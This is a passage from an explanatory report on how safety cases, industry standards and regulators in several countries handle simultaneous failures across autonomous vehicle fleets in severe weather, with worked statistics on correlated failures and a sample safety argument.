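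That benefit disappears if the second model is much worse. If it fails three times as often as the first, switching half the fleet doubles the average number of failures. Each model also gets only half the fleet's driving experience, so rare faults take longer to find, and engineers have to test every change twice. When a storm reveals a weakness that both models share, the operator has to fix each model before the whole fleet is safe.

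## How do safety cases and regulators deal with fleet-wide failure?

Regulators and standards bodies mostly assess automated vehicles one at a time, or by average harm per mile or hour. None of the main standards or laws appears to limit how many vehicles may fail together in one storm. Developers could set such a limit in their own safety cases, but Waymo and Aurora don't seem to have published one.

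### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this truck is acceptably safe to drive from Dallas to Houston with nobody on board". The developer divides the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly, and gives an argument for why the smaller claims are enough to establish the original one.

A developer might support the claim that a truck can stop for any stationary vehicle in fog by arguing that the truck measures visibility correctly, drives slowly enough for that visibility and brakes as expected. Track tests and brake inspections could supply the evidence. But the argument can fail even if all the evidence is sound. For example, if engineers ran every test with clean sensors, the results don't show how well the truck measures visibility with slush on its cameras.

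Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. A good safety case lists its defeaters, and the developer either answers each one with more evidence or accepts it as a remaining risk. Some defeaters matter much more for a fleet than for one vehicle. If a sensor heater fails in one freezing storm in 1,000, a developer may reasonably accept that risk for a single truck. But if 500 trucks are in the same storm, they could all lose their sensors at once.

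A safety case can also include evidence about the company itself. Aurora's *Safety case framework development and tailoring* includes internal audit reports as evidence that staff follow the company's processes. A developer may be too easily convinced by its own case, so Waymo has one team write the case, other people run the tests it relies on, and a separate reviewer check for bias, though all of them work for Waymo.

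### What the standards cover

ISO 26262, an international standard last revised in 2018, deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. Part 9, clause 7 covers dependent failures, in which one cause disables several components or one failed component disables another. If a car has two braking computers, for example, engineers have to check that a single loss of power can't stop both.

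A fleet needs the same kind of analysis, but ISO 26262 applies it to the parts of an "item", which is normally a system within one vehicle. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) defines the item as an automated vehicle and the infrastructure that supports it while it drives. That definition would include servers and remote staff, but it still wouldn't require anyone to count the vehicles that fail at once. Koopman and Widen write that in practice carmakers assess each hazard separately, with "no explicit requirements to examine relationships between risks presented by multiple unrelated hazards". ISO 26262 also defines harm as physical injury to people, so it doesn't easily cover a hundred stalled cars that delay an ambulance.

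ISO 21448, from 2022, covers dangerous behaviour when nothing is broken. A camera may work as designed and still not detect a truck in fog. In the standard's terms, the camera has a performance insufficiency and the fog is a triggering condition. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they know about them and whether the system handles them safely, then try to shrink the two unsafe groups. Aurora classifies icy roads as known and unsafe, and doesn't send out its trucks when roads are icy.

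According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 21448 concentrates on how the vehicle behaves and assumes that most losses will come from crashes. An engineer can therefore list freezing fog as a triggering condition without asking how many vehicles will encounter it at the same time. The standard's method could easily extend to a fleet, because a storm is a triggering condition for every vehicle in it. Clause 13 covers monitoring after release, which could reveal clusters of failures if the operator looked for them.

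Common causes of performance insufficiencies are also harder to remove than common causes of faults. Engineers can often isolate two computers from each other, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that they can only reduce the influence of factors that limit several sensors at once, for example by using different types of sensor. The article therefore recommends modelling the statistical dependence that remains. It mainly covers redundancy within one vehicle, but the same reasoning applies to multiple vehicles in the same storm.

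UL 4600, a US standard published in 2020, covers the whole safety case and comes closest to dealing with fleets. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the standard concerns the quality of the safety argument and is not a test that a vehicle can pass. According to Koopman and Widen, UL 4600 counts damage to property and the environment as well as injuries, and strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards.

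Slides by Edge Case Research (2020), where Koopman was chief technology officer, list data networks and cloud computing, which a whole fleet can depend on, among the things a UL 4600 safety case should consider. The slides also describe safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the assumptions in a safety case hold up on the road. For example, if a developer assumed that no more than five vehicles would ever stop in the same fog bank, a sixth would trigger a review. However, UL 4600 lets developers define "safe" in their own safety cases, so they can leave out such a claim.

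The newest of the four, ISO/TS 5083 (2025), is a technical specification for vehicles that can drive themselves without constant supervision. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and gives guidance on design, verification and validation. Its published scope does not mention joint failures across a fleet.

### How Waymo and Aurora decide on a release

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's safety staff published the twelve criteria the company uses to approve a release. They left out the numerical targets because they think industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) also says that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready.

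Once a release meets the criteria, Waymo's Safety Board decides how to deploy it. The board can restrict the ODD, for example by leaving out denser fog, and install the software gradually. It can also cap the fleet's total mileage and divide the permitted miles among cities. Favarò and colleagues give weather as a reason for dividing the miles, since rainfall within the ODD may be heavier or less predictable in one city than in another.

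A mileage cap limits expected harm but not the size of the worst event. Suppose Waymo allows a million miles a week, driven by 1,000 cars. If all the cars are in one city, a single storm could expose all 1,000. If they are split evenly among ten cities, a storm over one city exposes at most 100, though the expected number of failures may be the same. Dividing the miles among cities can reduce the clustering of failures, but only if the Safety Board considers how many cars one storm could cover.

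One of Waymo's criteria covers improper stops and strandings, especially stops near fast roads. Waymo compares the predicted rate of these events with a target. But a fleet that strands one car every ten days has about the same yearly rate as one that strands 36 cars in a single hour and none for the rest of the year. To distinguish between them, Waymo would need a second target, for the number of cars stranded at once. It may have one, but the published criteria don't include it.

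Waymo can't yet combine all its risks into one number, according to Favarò and colleagues, so the Safety Board has to judge the criteria together. Waymo separately reviews whether it can manage incidents at the scale of each release. A storm that strands hundreds of cars would most naturally come up in that review, but the paper doesn't describe what the review tests.

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a similar decision process, in which a Safety Review Board of senior leaders examines outstanding risks and has to approve every launch. Aurora has to complete a safety case for each particular use and ODD before trucks drive without people on board. At its commercial launch, Aurora limited driverless trucks to sustained winds of up to 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph.

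If an Aurora truck can't clean its sensors well enough, it heads for a mapped stopping place on a road beside the highway if it can. Aurora argues that the truck's backup systems are very unlikely to fail at the same time and for the same reason as the main ones. Its list of redundant systems includes steering, braking, power and computing, but not the sensors. The sensors have overlapping coverage, but they are all exposed to the same weather.

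Aurora also recreated fatal crashes involving heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and Aurora concluded that the system would have prevented all 29. This is useful evidence about how one truck behaves, but it doesn't show what would happen if several trucks reached the same fog bank.

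Waymo and Aurora both handle severe weather mainly by limiting where and when they drive. Waymo's published approach includes fleet size in the release decision, while Aurora's argument about common causes of failure concerns a single truck. This may be partly because Aurora wrote its report before its first driverless trips, when it had no driverless fleet.

### What the critics want

Koopman and Widen listed mass strandings among the problems that existing definitions of safety handle badly. In one such stranding, concert crowds overloaded a mobile network and robotaxis stopped on a street elsewhere in the city. In April 2024, Koopman and Widen asked what would happen if a disaster cut communications or power to traffic signals. San Francisco's power cut 20 months later partly showed what would happen.

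After the power cut, Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). He and Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, also said operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size (Carrier Management, 2025). Waymo replied that it had set up its confirmation process during early deployment and was now adapting it to its current scale. This partly supports the critics' point, since Waymo adapted the process only after it had failed.

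Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, expects every tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new set of oddities into real problems. If regulators required a permit at each step, they could ask for evidence about fleet-wide failure before granting it. But counting vehicles is a crude test, because a company with 1,000 cars in one city could have a bigger storm problem than one with 3,000 cars across 20 cities.

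Delaying a safe fleet also delays its benefits. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law-review article, argues with some qualifications that robotaxis should replace the private car as the dominant form of transport. One reason is that they are likely to be much newer than the average US vehicle, which is more than 12 years old. A permit that required specific evidence would probably reduce these benefits less than a fixed cap on fleet size, because an operator could expand its fleet by providing that evidence.

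The newsletter writers Phil and Jun object in *Weekly News* that, when Waymo deals with recalls, it repeatedly announces a fix and then has to admit further problems. They quote Waymo as saying that it restricted freeway driving voluntarily, told regulators before they asked, and chose to file a recall. Both accounts can be true, because an operator can act quickly and openly without knowing whether its fix will work in the next storm.

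There is also disagreement about whether to judge safety by overall statistics or by single events. According to a comment on Koopman's blog, apparently his own, it will take years to learn how safe robotaxis are overall, and the public will judge them incident by incident in the meantime. Favarò and colleagues call this a false choice and use both. But a fleet can do well on both and still be vulnerable to a storm, because an average doesn't show whether failures are clustered, and a test of one car in one situation can't produce a cluster.

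### How much does a quiet storm prove?

If 1,000 vehicles drive through a storm and none fails, the result looks like 1,000 successes. When failures are correlated, however, the vehicles are largely repeating the same test. Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would measure the failure rate equally well:

n_eff = N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]

N is the number of vehicles in the storm and ρ is the intra-storm correlation. With 1,000 vehicles and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is about ten.

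| Vehicles in one storm | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 17 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 |

The effective sample size from one storm cannot exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, sending 9,000 more vehicles through the same storm adds almost no evidence, while driving through a second storm doubles the evidence.

If no failures occur in n independent trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the probability of failure per trial, p, with 95 percent confidence. The rule comes from solving (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

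At the US average of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need a record of about 268 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than average. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper that Schneier cites in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, argues that regulators will need measures other than side-by-side comparisons. The 268-million-mile figure also assumes that failures are independent.

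Suppose a fleet of 1,000 vehicles gets through 30 severe storms without a failure. If each vehicle's performance in each storm were independent, this would count as 30,000 trials, and the rule of three would put the chance that a vehicle fails in a storm below 1 in 10,000. With a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is only about 300, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. This higher limit is approximate, because the effective sample size describes the uncertainty of an average, while the rule of three is based on the chance of seeing no failures.

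Counting storms is safer. Thirty storms without a failure show that fewer than about one storm in ten is bad enough to disable many vehicles. In the earlier example, one storm in 100 disabled about 100 vehicles out of 1,000. That fleet would still have a 74 percent chance of getting through 30 storms without a failure.

Showing that fewer than one in 100 severe storms is bad requires about 300 storms. At ten a year, that would take 30 years in one city, or three years in ten cities with separate weather. The storms also have to be relevant, since 300 rainstorms provide little evidence about freezing fog.

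New software makes the safety case harder, because the old version's performance in past storms may not show how the new version will perform. An operator can partly solve this problem by replaying recorded sensor data through the new software, as Aurora does with data from its trucks. A replay can test whether the new version detects a truck that the old one missed, but it can't fully test what happens next, because a car that braked earlier would have recorded different data.

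Besides counting crashes, operators can measure the share of vehicles in each storm that drive too fast to stop within the distance at which they detect obstacles. From thirty storms, they could learn a good deal about how that share varies between storms, but little about the worst storm in 300.

### A sample argument for one fleet

Suppose an operator with 1,000 cars in one metropolitan area claims that no single weather event causes more than five simultaneous hazardous failures. The operator has to define these terms. Here, a hazardous failure is a car stopping in a live lane of a fast road or not braking for an obstacle there, and failures are simultaneous if they happen within the same hour. Nobody can guarantee such a limit in every storm, so the operator also states that at most one severe storm in 100 will exceed it.

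The operator could then argue in five steps.

| Step | Evidence needed | What is public today |
|---|---|---|
| At most 40 cars are on the affected fast roads when the hazard begins | Dispatch records, including storms that forecasters missed | A few exposure counts |
| Nearly all of these cars detect that their sensing has become too poor | Missed detections in each storm, checked against roadside visibility sensors | No results by storm |
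| Cars that detect the problem slow down and leave the lane safely | Tests on wet and icy roads, and a map of stopping places and their capacity | Descriptions, but no failure rates |
| The operator keeps later cars away | Timed drills, some with the mobile network switched off | Response times from a few incidents |
| No shared fault defeats several steps at once | A list of shared parts, forecasts, networks, staff and software releases, with a test for each | Partial descriptions |

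The second step is the weakest today. It requires an independent record of how far a car could see, and the operator needs results for each storm instead of one average. NHTSA's evidence on Tesla's FSD shows that perception can degrade without the system detecting it, although a driver supervises that system.

Suppose each of the 40 cars fails to detect poor visibility 5 percent of the time, every miss leads to a hazardous failure, and no further cars arrive. If the misses are independent, more than five cars fail in about one storm in 70, which is slightly worse than the operator promised. If instead half the cars miss the poor visibility in one storm in ten and none do in the others, the average miss rate is still 5 percent, but more than five cars fail in about one storm in ten.

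The operator can avoid this uncertainty by allowing only five cars at a time on a stretch of freeway where fog is likely. The limit holds even if every car there makes the same mistake, so the operator doesn't need to know ρ. But the cap works only if it applies before the fog arrives and one storm can't reach several such stretches. The cap would also make the service much less useful, so an operator would want to relax it as evidence for the second step accumulated.

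The safety case should also list the remaining doubts. For example, roadside sensors might fail in the same storms as the cars' sensors, or cars on ordinary streets might move onto the freeway when the streets flood. An assessor who doesn't work for the operator is more likely to think of such cases and has less reason to dismiss them.

### What regulators can require or order

No rule in force in late 2026 appears to cap how many vehicles may fail together. Some rules limit fleets indirectly, and several regulators can take a whole fleet off the road.

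The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted its first international rules for driverless systems on June 24, 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation 185 covers cars, buses and trucks (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals, including EU members, the UK and Japan. A companion Global Technical Regulation is for a different group of countries, including the United States and China, and is not binding in any of them until that country writes it into its own laws.

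Under these rules, manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system and monitor vehicles after deployment (UN News, 2026). The safety case must contain claims, arguments and evidence, and manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Japan's representative told WP.29 that the drafts relied more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs).

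Because of this flexibility, an approval authority could question a manufacturer about storms, but the manufacturer has no fixed limit to meet. The reports could reveal clusters of failures only if they gave the time and place of each failure and the number of vehicles that coped. New UN regulations normally enter into force about six months after countries receive formal notice, so Regulation 185 was probably not yet binding in late 2026. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

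The EU already had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles, which the European Commission adopted in 2022. They include a suggested overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. For 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day, this allows about 0.37 deaths a year. The fleet could meet the target with one single-death crash every three years or one 100-death pileup every 280 years. Unlike a steep F–N line, the target therefore doesn't penalise clustering deaths in one crash.

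The EU rules originally covered only small series of up to 1,500 cars of one type a year, although the Commission planned to lift that cap. The cap slowed the growth of any one fleet, but it wasn't a limit on risk. National authorities can restrict or withdraw vehicles that pose a serious risk, even if they have type approval. Because an approval covers a whole type, withdrawing it can affect every vehicle with the same design.

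In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how its authorised vehicles drive. Ministers must set safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but that standard doesn't by itself limit how many vehicles can fail together. Regulators will be able to fine companies, order them to fix problems, and suspend or withdraw authorisation. The government planned to allow permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so most of these powers were not yet in use in late 2026.

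China relies on national rules and local permits. Its market regulator can order recalls, and since 2025 carmakers have had to report software updates to the authorities before sending them to vehicles. Officials can therefore stop a faulty update from reaching a whole fleet, if they recognise the fault. Trial guidelines from 2023 allow driverless taxis to rely on remote safety staff only if there is at least one for every three cars. Waymo had one remote assistant on duty for about every 43 cars in February 2026, although the two jobs may not be the same. A one-to-three ratio would prevent most queues for remote help in a storm, but it isn't clear how strictly cities apply it. China also halted new licences after the Wuhan stoppage.

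The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards written mainly for conventional cars, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. According to Koopman and Widen, the agency typically looks for a pattern of crashes or incidents, so it usually acts after several failures. A recall can cover a whole fleet, but recall forms, such as the one Waymo filed over the flood, list the percentage of vehicles with the defect, not how many might fail at once.

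For trucks, FMCSA can order a carrier out of service if its operations pose an imminent hazard. Texas, where Aurora runs most of its routes, began requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles in 2026, and officials can suspend or restrict that authorisation.

California has the broadest powers among the US regulators described here. Its DMV approves an ODD for each company, and a Waymo filing includes the map and conditions that the DMV approved in November 2025. The DMV can also suspend or restrict permits, as it did with the freeway ban. In 2025 it proposed rules that would let it restrict a company's fleet size or the weather its vehicles drive in. With those powers, a regulator could limit how many vehicles drive in one storm without estimating ρ.

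Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can also send an operator a message that marks out an area, and the operator then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it. If one of its vehicles reaches the area every 20 seconds, about six more will arrive in that time. The two minutes begin only when an official sends the message, so the law can't help with a fog bank that nobody has reported.
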